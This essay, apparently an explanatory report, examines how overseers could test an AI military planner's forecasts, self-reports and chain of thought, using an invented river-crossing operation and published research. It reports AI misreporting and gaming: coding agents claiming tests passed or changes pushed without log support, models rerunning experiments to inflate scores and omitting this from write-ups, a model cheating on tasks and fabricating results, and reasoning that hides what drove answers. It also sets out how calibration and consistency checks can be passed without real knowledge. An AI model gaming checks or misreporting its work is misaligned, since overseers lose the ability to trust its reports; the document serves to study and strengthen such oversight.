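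Bob corresponds to the planner, and the wet and dry days correspond to checkpoints that the force meets or misses. An overseer tests the planner's calibration by checking whether about 80 percent of its 0.80 forecasts came true. This is the best-known test of forecasters, and it is manipulable.

### Passing the calibration test without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against Nature. A forecaster who never randomizes can lose badly, because it might rain exactly when his forecast is below 50 percent. Foster and Vohra show that a forecaster who randomizes can become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather.

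One simple way to do this uses only the forecaster's past errors. Suppose he forecasts in steps of ten percentage points. He looks for two neighboring forecasts, say 60 and 70 percent, where it has rained more than 60 percent of the time after the lower one and less than 70 percent of the time after the higher one. Then he picks one of the two at random. Rain worsens the record of the lower forecast and improves that of the higher one, and a dry day does the reverse. If he picks with the right odds, his errors stay small whether or not it rains.

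Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, note that researchers often model Nature as an adversary who sees everything the forecaster does except his random choices. This fairly describes an enemy who has stolen the plan. But the method needs many forecasts. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, proves that N³ periods guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 forecasts would be enough for an error of 0.1. A planner might make that many in simulations but probably not in real wars.

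This matters even if the planner isn't cheating on purpose. If its developers rewarded it for calibration, it might learn how often each kind of forecast comes true and adjust its probabilities to match. They would then be right on average, which is of some use to an overseer. But the overseer might not be able to use them to tell an operation that is about to fail from one that is about to succeed.

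In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) give an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100 percent chance of rain before each wet day and 0 percent before each dry one, while another says 50 percent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they differ in their *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, which is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Foster and Hart therefore recommend using the Brier score to identify expertise. But the score has no natural pass mark. A score of 0.25 is poor for weather that alternates but the best anyone can expect for tosses of a fair coin, and an overseer may not know which of these a campaign resembles.

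### Why cleverer tests fail too

*A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) summarizes results that rule out a large class of other tests. A *prequential* test uses only what happened and the forecasts made along the way. If the enemy still holds the bridge after day 6, such a test uses the planner's forecast about the reserve in that situation and ignores what the planner would have forecast if the force had taken the bridge.

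Sandroni proved in 2003 that if an informed expert is likely to pass a prequential test of finite length, an ignorant one can randomize its forecasts in a way that is also likely to pass. Later work extended this result to tests with no fixed end date and to infinitely long records.

The proof depends on Alice's test seldom rejecting an expert who knows the true odds. If Bob knew which odds Nature was using, he would therefore probably pass by announcing them. The minimax theorem then implies that he can do almost as well without knowing them, whatever Nature does, by picking a theory at random from one fixed distribution. To prevent this with a prequential test, Alice would have to reject real experts more often.

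These results have gaps that an overseer could use. They show that a strategy for beating the test exists, but often not how to find it. Olszewski and Sandroni mention a prequential test by Fortnow and Vohra that takes a great deal of computation to beat, though that is less reassuring with a superhuman planner than with a human forecaster. No strategy beats every prequential test at once, so keeping the test secret may help. Drawing the test at random from a known list doesn't help, because Bob can choose a strategy that accounts for each test's chance of being drawn.

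The results also assume that Alice knows nothing about the weather, while an overseer knows a lot about war, such as how far a brigade can march in a night. But some kinds of knowledge help little. Sandroni and Shmaya show that if Alice knows that the order of wet and dry days doesn't matter, as with tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown, she could catch an ignorant Bob from an infinite record, but not from any finite one.

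### Asking for the whole theory beforehand

Olszewski and Sandroni's own test avoids the problem by using the forecasts that prequential tests ignore. In a simplified version, Alice makes an endless list of possible weather sequences, so varied that any finite stretch of weather is the beginning of at least one of them. For each sequence, she sets a date late enough that, according to Bob's theory, the weather is very unlikely to follow the sequence up to that date and depart from it later. These probabilities must add up to less than one in a thousand. If the weather follows a listed sequence past its date and then leaves the list, she rejects the theory.

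Bob is therefore almost sure to pass if he knows the odds. But if he doesn't, then however he randomizes his forecasts, there are sequences of weather on which he is practically certain to fail. To set the dates, Alice has to know what Bob would forecast along every sequence on her list, even though nearly all of those sequences will never happen.

This is a good argument for demanding all of a planner's branches, with their probabilities, before day 1. An overseer who keeps only the forecasts for events that occurred loses the ones this kind of test needs. Similarly, the check on the planner's sudden 0.90 after the force lost the bridge worked because it used the forecast for a history in which the force held the bridge.

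A complete theory for 30 yes-or-no checkpoints would contain more than a billion forecasts, one for every history that could come before a checkpoint. That is too many to read, but the overseer could store a frozen copy of the planner before day 1 and question it later. If the live planner claims on day 10 that two misses were always compatible with a 0.60 chance of success, the overseer can ask the copy for its estimate after two misses. The copy would also need the patrol reports and radio intercepts that the live planner had received, and someone would have to invent them for histories that never happened.

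Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail their test, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth. The set of sequences on which the expert fails is large in a topological sense, but its probability could be tiny. If only a finite number of sets of odds are possible, an ignorant Bob can randomize so that he nearly always passes under each of them. The theorem shows that a tester who starts out ignorant needs the unrealized branches to rule out this kind of manipulation, but an overseer who collects them may still fail to catch a bad planner.

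### Forecasters who can learn

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, redefine an expert as someone who can find things out, but who may know no more than a charlatan at the start. This makes it possible to design a contract that every expert should accept and that a charlatan with certain beliefs should refuse.

A military version of their example has an enemy reserve that follows one of two plans. It goes east with probability 0.75 under one plan and west with probability 0.75 under the other. A patrol identifies the right plan three times out of four. The planner receives 45 points, names the direction it considers less likely, and loses 100 points if the reserve goes that way. A planner that thinks the two directions equally likely and can't use the patrol expects to lose 5 points. A planner that can use the patrol reduces the chance of the penalty from 0.50 to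 0.375 and expects to gain 7.5 points, minus the points deducted for the patrol.

A charlatan who feels sure that the reserve will go east would still accept the contract, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can deter every charlatan. An AI planner may also be unable to refuse. But the overseer can apply the same idea by comparing the planner's forecasts before and after it receives new intelligence. If the later forecasts are no more accurate, either the intelligence was worthless or the planner can't use it. Whitmeyer and Zhang cite evidence from geopolitical forecasting that people who revised their forecasts more often also looked at more information and became more accurate, though their first forecasts were no better than other people's.

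### Forecasters with rivals

Choosing between two forecasters is easier than deciding whether one of them knows the truth. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) ranks two experts by the probability each gave to the full sequence of events that occurred. An expert's rank is its probability divided by the sum of both experts' probabilities. If the plan missed both checkpoints, a system that had given that outcome a probability of 0.20 would rank at 0.80 against a planner that had given it 0.05.

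A high rank doesn't mean that a forecaster is right. Kavaler and Smorodinsky imagine a fair coin deciding whether it rains, with one forecaster always saying 60 percent and the other always saying 10 percent. After five wet days and five dry ones, the first ranks above 0.99, although both are wrong. Kavaler and Smorodinsky also describe Al-Najjar and Weinstein's result that if one of two experts knows the truth, comparing likelihoods will identify that expert. The exception is when the other expert's forecasts are also close to the truth, in which case choosing the wrong one does little harm. The result gives no such guarantee if neither expert knows anything.

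Feinberg and Stewart proposed a finer comparison, which Kavaler and Smorodinsky also describe. It checks calibration separately for every combination of forecasts, such as all the events to which the planner gave 0.80 and the rival gave 0.50. If only half of those events happen, the planner is overconfident on the events where the rival disagrees with it, even if its 0.80 forecasts are accurate overall. This would be a useful check on a planner, but it needs a lot of data because there are 121 combinations if both systems round to the nearest tenth.

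*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) describes a contract that screens experts using forecasts of only one event. It pays each expert a small bonus plus the amount by which that expert's Brier score beats the rival's. An ignorant expert should refuse the contract because the rival might know the truth. But two ignorant experts who give identical forecasts both collect the bonus. Since AI systems make many of the same errors, two planners from the same company would be a poor choice for this contract.

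### How much a forecast should move

An overseer can also look at how much a planner's forecast changes over time. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, add up the squares of the changes in a forecast from the start until the result is known. If the forecaster starts with the right probability *p* and updates rationally, this total equals *p*(1 − *p*) on average.

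They illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin and a forecast that both will be heads. The forecast starts at 0.25. Half the time the first toss is tails and the forecast drops to 0, a movement of 0.0625. Otherwise it rises to 0.50 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

For a plan with a 0.80 chance of success, the expected movement is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. (The chance of success after both misses is also 0.16, by coincidence.) If the planner's forecast falls to 0.40 after bad news, then returns to 0.80 once the planner has explained the news away, these two changes alone add 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, twice the movement expected for the whole operation.

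A rational planner's forecast will occasionally make such a round trip. From 0.80, it has at most a one-in-three chance of ever falling to 0.40, because at that chance the average stays at 0.80 only if the forecast rises to 1 in all other cases. From 0.40, it has at most a one-in-two chance of returning to 0.80. The probability of a full round trip is therefore at most one in six, and the probability of two is at most one in 36. An overseer who decided before day 1 to watch for this pattern would have good reason to be suspicious after the second round trip.

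Augenblick and Rabin's test is weaker because it doesn't require anyone to choose a pattern beforehand. By their bound, a rational forecast that starts at 0.80 has at most a 5 percent chance of moving more than about 2.2 in total, and a forecast would have to make seven round trips to exceed that. The test is much stronger when applied across several operations. If the planner made one round trip in each, its average movement would be about 0.48, three times what it should be. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the multi-operation version only when the total movement is at least 3, which seven such operations would normally reach.

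People often revise their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin studied over three thousand forecasters who predicted geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved 20 percent more than their gains in certainty justified. A computer model's forecasts of baseball games moved slightly too little, and prices on a sports betting market moved about the right amount.

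The random noise that Akke and colleagues corrected for can also look like movement. If a planner's forecast changed by 0.05 every day for no reason, that would add 0.075 to the measured movement over 30 days, almost half the expected total.

The test is much worse at catching a planner that revises its forecast too little. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a candidate who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe slightly raises a rational forecast of his victory, and if he wins, the forecast has barely moved in total. Because a steady forecast can be right, no single operation can show that a planner was too steady. By Augenblick and Rabin's most cautious bounds, even 20 operations aren't enough.

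### Counting what happens after two misses

A planner can pass the movement test by refusing to learn anything. Suppose it keeps its forecast at 0.80 until the result is known, whatever happens at the bridge. The final movement is 0.04 if the operation succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, and

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

A rational forecast moves in exactly this way. The planner is calibrated as well, because 80 percent of its operations succeed. It would also pass the test that He and colleagues used on language models, since a belief that never changes has no predictable changes.

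The overseer can expose this planner by looking only at operations that missed both checkpoints. Of 1,000 operations like the invented one, about 50 miss both, and about 8 of those succeed. About 40 would succeed if the forecast of 0.80 were accurate for them. The table compares this planner with two others, using invented figures.

| Planner's behavior | Average movement | Average Brier score on day 10 | Forecast after both misses |
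|---|---|---|---|
| Updates by Bayes' rule | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Stays at 0.80 throughout | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Falls to 0.40 once, then returns to 0.80 by day 10 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The Brier score separates the first planner from the other two, but the count also shows where those two go wrong. About 100 operations would be enough for this, rather than 1,000, because they would produce five that missed both checkpoints. The probability that at most one of those five succeeded would be less than 1 percent if the true chance of success were 0.80, and about 82 percent if it were 0.16.

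Even 100 similar operations are more than most armies will fight against one enemy. The overseer could count every operation that missed at least one checkpoint, which would give about 35 cases in 100. About 19 of those would succeed, while the planner's forecast implies 28. With only 20 operations, about 4 would succeed where the forecast implies 5 or 6, and luck could easily explain the difference.

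The overseer should choose the group of cases beforehand, because someone who searches through enough groups can make any planner look bad. A planner that knew which group the overseer would count could prepare by learning to give 0.16 after two misses, but the overseer would then at least have the right number for those cases.

### Consistency is easier to fake than knowledge

When there are too few results to count, an overseer can still check whether a planner's forecasts contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, in this way. On boards without pawns, rotating or mirroring the position shouldn't change who is winning, but in rare cases it drastically changed the program's estimate. An amateur could see that at least one of the two estimates was wrong. Deliberately searching for such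 failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling. A staff could similarly mirror the map and rename the units to see whether the planner's forecast changes.

Forecasting systems still make simpler mistakes, such as breaking basic rules of probability. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that separate forecasts from GPT-5.1 with news retrieval often did this. The problem can grow when a system combines several models. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) split the possible winners of New York's 2026 election for governor among different models, and their probabilities for the three outcomes added up to about 1.33 instead of 1. A campaign planner made of separate modules for logistics, intelligence and maneuver could have the same fault.

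Other evidence is more favorable. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models it tested reliably handled simple structures such as mutually exclusive outcomes. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models updated their beliefs more coherently. A superhuman planner will therefore probably pass the easy checks, but passing them will reveal little about whether it understands the enemy.

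A system can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate, and once consistency is the target, it is no longer a sign of skill. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* found that some checks, especially those on conditional probabilities, strongly predicted which forecasters would be accurate. But when the researchers corrected a forecaster's answers to satisfy particular checks, it did no better on other checks and its forecasts were no more accurate.

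Yuan and colleagues compared several ways to repair inconsistent forecasts. Adjusting the numbers until they were consistent removed every violation they measured but improved the Brier score by less than 3 percent. Using a language model without special training also removed every violation but made the score 4 percent worse. Their own method, a small model trained to use the forecaster's reasoning as well as its numbers, improved the score by 9 percent and removed most of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the improvement was again under 3 percent.

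A planner could make the easy repairs itself before submitting its forecasts, so a consistent set of numbers is weak evidence of knowledge. The better repair might also work less well on a superhuman plan, because the checking model would have to understand the planner's reasoning.

### Forecasts that change what happens

In the theorems about Alice and Bob, the forecaster doesn't control the weather, but a planner writes the orders, so it can try to make its own forecasts come true.

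The planner can also affect the outcome honestly, because the commander acts on its forecast. Suppose it gives the upstream crossing a 0.90 chance of success. The commander then sends a brigade, and crossings with a brigade succeed 90 percent of the time. If the planner had forecast 0.30, the commander would have sent only a company, and crossings with a company succeed 30 percent of the time. Either forecast would be calibrated and consistent with everything else the planner had filed.

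*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* acknowledges that its method doesn't handle such cases, in which several predictions would each prove accurate if people acted on them. It calls this issue critical for superhuman models used for high-stakes decisions. The overseer can reduce the problem by asking for a separate forecast for each size of force, such as 0.90 with a brigade and 0.30 with a company. The commander then sees both numbers before choosing, but the crossing will test only the forecast for the force that is sent.

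## Whether an AI's account of its own changes can be believed

An overseer who wants to know why a planner changed course could also read its reasons. Rationalization is partly a matter of timing, because a reason that came after a decision can defend it but can't have helped produce it. Historians had to work out the order from dated letters and diaries, but many current AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, in a *chain of thought*. An overseer could store every line with the time it was written. If the planner wrote on day 8 that losses at the bridge were too high and moved the crossing on day 9, the record would seem to show that the reason wasn't a rationalization.

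In 2025, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* argued for reading a model's chain of thought, which it compared to a scratchpad the model uses to remember intermediate steps and to plan. METR conceded that nobody should take everything on the scratchpad at face value, but its experiments suggested that the chain of thought might contain enough information to monitor models in practice. Hill and Blair, by contrast, expect an AI's explanations to be comforting inventions.

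An overseer might read the reasoning a system writes while it is deciding, or its *self-report*, the account it gives afterwards of what it did and why. The evidence differs for these two kinds of account.

### Plans, logs and reports in coding sessions

The most direct evidence on self-reports comes from programming. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which software developers gave work to AI coding agents. In most sessions the agent ended with a report, and in many it also stated a plan along the way. The software running the agents logged 355,942 actions, such as reading a file or running a command. The agents didn't write this log, so it can be used to check both the plans and the reports.

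Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted every planned step, logged action and reported action into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and then compared the three sequences. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it twice and downloads a package, but never runs the tests. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log in the planned order, so the agent's *divergence* from its plan is one-third.

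The agent then reports that it read the file, edited it and ran the tests. All three reported steps match the plan, but only two match the log. Subtracting the share that match the log (two-thirds) from the share that match the plan (one) gives a *repair index* of one-third. A positive index means the report is closer to the plan than to the log, and a negative index means the reverse.

Agents routinely departed from their plans. On average, they left out 27.7 percent of the planned steps, and their mean divergence was 0.36. Divergence did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. This gives some support to the view that departing from a plan isn't in itself a sign of failure, although developers may also rewrite good code or overlook bad code.

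On average, a report referred to about one in eleven of the actions in its session. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. Its lists scored 0.20 against the logs, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Agents' reports did not generally resemble their plans more than their work, and the median repair index was zero. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled that plan, with a correlation of 0.55. If a campaign planner behaved the same way, its report would be least reliable after its biggest departures from the plan.

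Some of that correlation is built into the measure. When an agent carries out its whole plan in order, any sequence of steps that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the repair index can't rise above zero. The more the agent departs from the plan, the higher the index can go. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three records, but that doesn't remove this effect. They also classified plans and reports by their wording, but classified logged actions by the tool or command used, which may make a plan and its report look more alike than they are.

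The evidence from the sessions with the largest departures is harder to dismiss. An accurate report of work that had little in common with the plan should score below zero, but the typical report in this group scored above zero. So the reports probably do drift toward the plan, but less than the correlation suggests.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count unsupported claims. When simple rules couldn't match a claim to the log, a language model decided whether the log supported it. They checked 99 of these decisions by hand and agreed with the model on only 56 percent. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.185, where 1 is perfect. The model accepted 67 percent of the claims, while the hand check accepted 36 percent. They therefore drew no conclusion from the model's overall finding that the log did not support 35 percent of claims. A similar check found that a model extracted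 steps from the agents' plans acceptably well. An overseer who used one AI system to check another's claims could easily get similarly lenient judgments.

One claim that failed the hand check was that all tests passed, though the agent had only searched the test files for text. Another was that the agent had pushed its changes to a remote copy of the project, but the log contained no push command.

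Even so, the study doesn't show that agents report false outcomes. The tests might have passed if the agent had run them, and a report can describe the steps wrongly but be right that the bug is gone. The study also doesn't show any intent to mislead, since an agent that used its plan as an outline for its summary would produce the same pattern.

### Research reports that left out known problems

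Intent is also unclear in a more serious case. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours on graphics processors to invent a method of training AI models. The benchmark was a recent human method that neither model had seen, and the better model achieved 15 percent of that method's gains.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Their transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some results, and Sol's didn't mention them. Owen and Bye can't tell how far this was cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior,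 and they add that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A planner could mislead in the same way on day 10 by reporting the two patrols that found weak defenses upstream and leaving out the four that found strong ones.

R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes similar selection. Agents running two research projects consulted several automated reviewers, gave too much weight to the most lenient one and cited it in their final reports. An overseer who wants second opinions on a change of plan should therefore get them directly from the other AI systems, so the planner can't choose which ones to pass on.

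Undetected cheating can also make a planner's record unreliable. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged cases of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results. METR tried to estimate the length of task the model could complete half the time. The result was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. A planner's record of successful simulations could be just as hard to interpret unless someone other than the planner checked how it had succeeded.

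Epoch AI's case also supports METR's argument for reading the scratchpad, because the transcripts revealed the purpose of the reruns, which the final reports had concealed.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, found the same difference between reasoning and final answers in a larger experiment. He gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 70 percent of them, ranging from 40 to 90 percent by model. By a rougher keyword count, about 87 percent of the reasoning acknowledged the hint, but only 29 percent of the final answers did.

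One kind of hint told the model that it had chosen a particular answer in an earlier conversation, though that answer was wrong. This put the model in a position like that of a planner that has already recommended a course of action. When models switched to the hinted answer, their reasoning acknowledged the hint only 36 percent of the time, the lowest rate for any written hint. A planner that kept attacking the bridge mainly because it had recommended the attack might likewise give some other reason.

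These rates depend heavily on the method. Classifying the same reasoning in a second way raised the figure for that hint to 69 percent. An earlier experiment with less explicit hints found that the model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged them 39 percent of the time, while Young found 75 percent.

A model that leaves a hint out of its explanation isn't necessarily rationalizing. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that tests for such omissions confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one, since no short text can contain everything that went into an answer. When they gave models more room to reason, the rate at which the models mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90 percent in some settings. This is a fair defense of the models, but an overseer still needs to know whether the omitted factor was the deciding one.

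*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) takes a stricter position and warns against treating written reasoning as a sufficient explanation without further checks. About 22 percent of the 1,000 recent papers it examined relied on such reasoning as an explanation. But it still recommends using the reasoning for monitoring, so its practical advice is closer to METR's than the title suggests.

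Rationalization also occurs when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested 15 leading models on variants of the same questions. The wording sometimes biased the models' answers, and their reasoning then justified those answers without mentioning the bias. This happened at low rates, and some of it might be because the models recalled different facts for different wordings.

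### When the decision happens

A dated chain of thought shows when the planner wrote down each reason, but the planner may have settled on the decision earlier. To find when models settle on an answer, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, 2026) cut off three models' reasoning after each sentence and made them answer at once. They used only problems on which the reasoning had helped. The answer usually settled in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. One model had often settled after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning, and another after 43 to 68 percent.

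After that point the models often went on questioning and rechecking the answer, with little effect. Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in one model's reasoning to see which parts affected the answer. When they changed a fifth of the numbers in the text before the answer settled, the answer stayed the same in 61 percent of cases, compared with 95 percent when they made the same change to the later text. So a planner's dated record could show it weighing two crossings at noon when it had already settled on one at eleven.

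How much of a model's written reasoning is for show depends on the problem. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small programs called probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On questions that mainly required recall, the probes could predict the answer long before a reader of the text could. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's internal activity and written reasoning approached the answer together. The difference between the two kinds of question was less clear in a second model.

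Boppana and colleagues also found that passages in which a model reversed itself appeared almost only in responses where its internal confidence had shifted a lot. This need not contradict the finding that rechecking has little effect, because they were comparing whole responses. Their results were inconsistent on whether a particular reversal in the text coincided with a shift inside the model. Frequent reversals are therefore a fair sign that the model was uncertain at some point, but they don't show when it settled on an answer.

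The difficulty of campaign planning may be a reason to expect a planner's written reasoning to be mostly genuine, but only if the planning is hard for that planner. On the same questions, larger models' final answers were easier to read from their internal activity early on. A superhuman planner might decide almost immediately what would take a human staff a week, then write pages of deliberation that had no effect on the choice.

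### Beliefs and actions in a grid world

Under mission command, the first question about a changed plan is whether the facts changed. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied how a model's picture of the facts relates to its choices. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a fully visible grid of 81 squares. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. At some of these points, they also asked it factual questions, such as whether it was holding the key.

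The model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, and in nearly every case where the text announced a choice, the preference had settled before the announcement. Okcu and colleagues examined 682 points at which the preferred move changed and checked six factual answers before and after each change. At least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 cases. In three other examples, the model answered correctly that a wall blocked its way and then chose to move into the wall.

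None of this shows that the model invented its reasons, since it could have found a better plan by reconsidering the same facts. But this does mean that an overseer can't assume the model's orders follow from its description of the battlefield, even if that description is accurate.

The written reasoning also affected the model's choice of move. When the researchers inserted a sentence asserting that the second-choice move was correct, the model switched to it every time if it had been less than 70 percent sure of its first choice, and 62.5 percent of the time even if it had been at least 95 percent sure. A neutral sentence changed the choice in less than 10 percent of cases. These results come from one small model in a world where nothing moves except the agent, so they are better evidence that beliefs and actions can diverge than of how often this would happen in a campaign.

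### Testing a reason by changing the alleged cause

An overseer can learn more from a stated reason by testing it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this by changing the alleged cause of a model's behavior and running the model again. In 26 of 30 attempts, one model misstated what a piece of code did. The suspected cause was that the code used the names "max" and "min" for numbers that weren't a maximum and a minimum. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b," the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

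Suppose the planner in the invented operation says it moved the crossing upstream because 600 soldiers were defending the bridge. The overseer could run a frozen copy of the planner 30 times on the same reports and 30 times with the 600 changed to 300. If the copy moves the crossing in 28 runs with 600 defenders but only 3 with 300, the number of defenders mattered. If it still moves the crossing in 27 runs with 300, something else was enough to produce the decision.

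The overseer could use this test without understanding the planner's reasoning. But the staff would have to make the other reports consistent with the smaller garrison, and the copy might behave differently if it recognized the test. The test also can't rule out that two reasons were each sufficient, in which case the planner would have named one real reason and left out the other.

A planner may have no special access to its own reasons. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior. Other models trained on the same data predicted that behavior equally well. When a model was trained to explain its behavior in its own words, its explanations helped weak models predict what it would do, but misled strong ones with confident claims that were often wrong.

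Self-explanations can still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behavior in related cases more accurately after reading its explanation. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. An overseer could therefore treat the planner's explanation as a good guess by a well-informed observer, and test it when the decision is important.

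Asking for better explanations won't necessarily produce better decisions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a self-driving model. Self-driving is one of the closest existing cases to an AI planning movement in the physical world. Further training often improved the routes the model chose, even when its stated reasons stayed the same or got worse. Rewarding the model for reasons that fit the scene, each other and the route then made it respond better to rare changes in the scene. But Foutter and colleagues warn that a model can give perfectly consistent reasons and still choose its route on some other basis.

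In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) found a similar split between what AI agents wrote and how they bid in auctions, though the agents ran on older models. Laying out the possible payoffs roughly halved the agents' errors, but their written plans showed no more understanding of the auction. Asking them to consider the worst case changed what they wrote but did not detectably improve their bids. An overseer who judged planners by how well they explained themselves might therefore choose the wrong one.

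### What an independent log adds

Admissions in a planner's reasoning deserve more weight than reassurances. Suppose, with invented figures, that the overseer thinks it equally likely that the planner did or didn't foresee losing the bridge. Suppose also that the planner would express surprise in its day 6 reasoning 60 percent of the time if it hadn't foreseen the loss, and 5 percent of the time if it had. If it expresses surprise, the probability that it hadn't foreseen the loss rises from 50 to 92 percent. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 30 percent.

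Training could remove even this evidence. Young describes an earlier experiment in which rewarding models for their answers made them exploit hints more often, yet their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. A planner rewarded only for winning simulated campaigns might similarly leave out some of what drove its choices.

The overseer should check what the planner did against a log that the planner doesn't write and can't edit. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing people the plan, the log and the report together, and flagging any reported outcome that no logged action verified. In the invented operation, different claims would need different checks.

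| Planner's claim on day 10 | Independent check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Scouts reached the upstream site on day 7 | Position reports from the scouts' radios | Why the planner sent them |
| The planner expected to lose the bridge | Forecasts filed before day 1 | Whether the planner believed those forecasts |
| The crossing moved because of the 600 defenders | Frozen copy of the planner, run with 300 | Whether another reason was also sufficient |
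| The far bank upstream is secure | Report from a patrol on that bank | What the enemy will do next |

A log of orders and movements can show that the planner sent boats upstream two days before it claims to have considered a crossing there, but not whether sending them was wise.

The coding results may not carry over to a campaign planner. Most of what a coding agent does passes through one program that can record it. A planner's orders might too, but news of their results would come from tired officers and from sensors that the enemy can jam or deceive. Checking that news would also be harder than rerunning a software test, because a commander who doubts that a riverbank is secure has to send soldiers there.

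The coding sessions were also a narrow sample. About 83 percent came from one tool, and fewer than half had both a log and a plan that the researchers could extract. The agents may have mentioned only one action in eleven because developers usually want a short summary, so that rate may not show how much an agent would leave out if a headquarters demanded a full account. A military planner would probably report in more detail, but it would also have to explain more changes that an enemy had forced on it, and the coding agents' reports leaned most toward the original plan when the agents had departed far from it.

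## Whether overseers would stop a failing plan in time

Good logs and dated forecasts help only if somebody acts on them. By day 10 of the invented operation, the person reading them may have argued for the plan, lost 150 soldiers to it and promised a superior that it would work. Psychologists have studied people in roughly this position for fifty years, but some of their best-known results have not replicated well.

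A failing plan isn't always one to stop, either. Whether to go on depends on the stakes as well as the odds.

### When the odds justify going on

Suppose that, compared with stopping now, continuing the plan would gain B if it succeeds and lose L if it fails. If the chance of success is *p*, continuing is worth *p*B − (1 − *p*)L on average, which is positive only while *p* exceeds L/(B + L).

According to the forecasts filed before day 1, the invented operation's chance of success falls from 0.80 to 0.40 after the first miss and to 0.16 after the second. If B and L are equal, the threshold is 0.50 and the overseer should stop after the first miss. If the loss from failure would be only a quarter of the gain from success, the threshold is 0.20 and the overseer should stop only after the second. Two overseers who agree on every fact can therefore be right to stop on different days, because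 they may value the route differently. That value is a human judgment, and people can record it before day 1 without understanding the plan.

The 150 casualties aren't in the formula because stopping won't undo them, but they still count toward the casualty limit in the commander's intent.

The formula also assumes that the overseer must either stop now or go on to the end. On day 6, the overseer could instead go on until day 10 and then decide. Let B and L both be 100. Going on to the end with a 0.40 chance of success would lose 20 on average. But there is an even chance that the enemy reserve will move by day 10, which would raise the chance of success to 0.64, and going on from there would gain 28 on average. If the reserve stays put, the overseer can halt on day 10. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay adds less than 28 to the loss from halting.

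A first miss may be a reason to set a date for stopping, even when the simple formula implies stopping at once. But the overseer could repeat this argument on day 10 and day 14, so it is a good argument only if the overseer names in advance the news that would justify going on.

### Halting in the middle of a river

Halting can also be the worst option. A battalion that stops halfway across a river has lost surprise, can't defend itself properly and may be unable to get back. The next table keeps success at 100 and failure at −100, both relative to halting on day 6, and adds invented penalties for halting later.

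| Point in the invented operation | Cost of halting then | Chance needed to go on | Chance by the filed forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 6, force still facing the bridge | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Day 10, boats waiting upstream | 20 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
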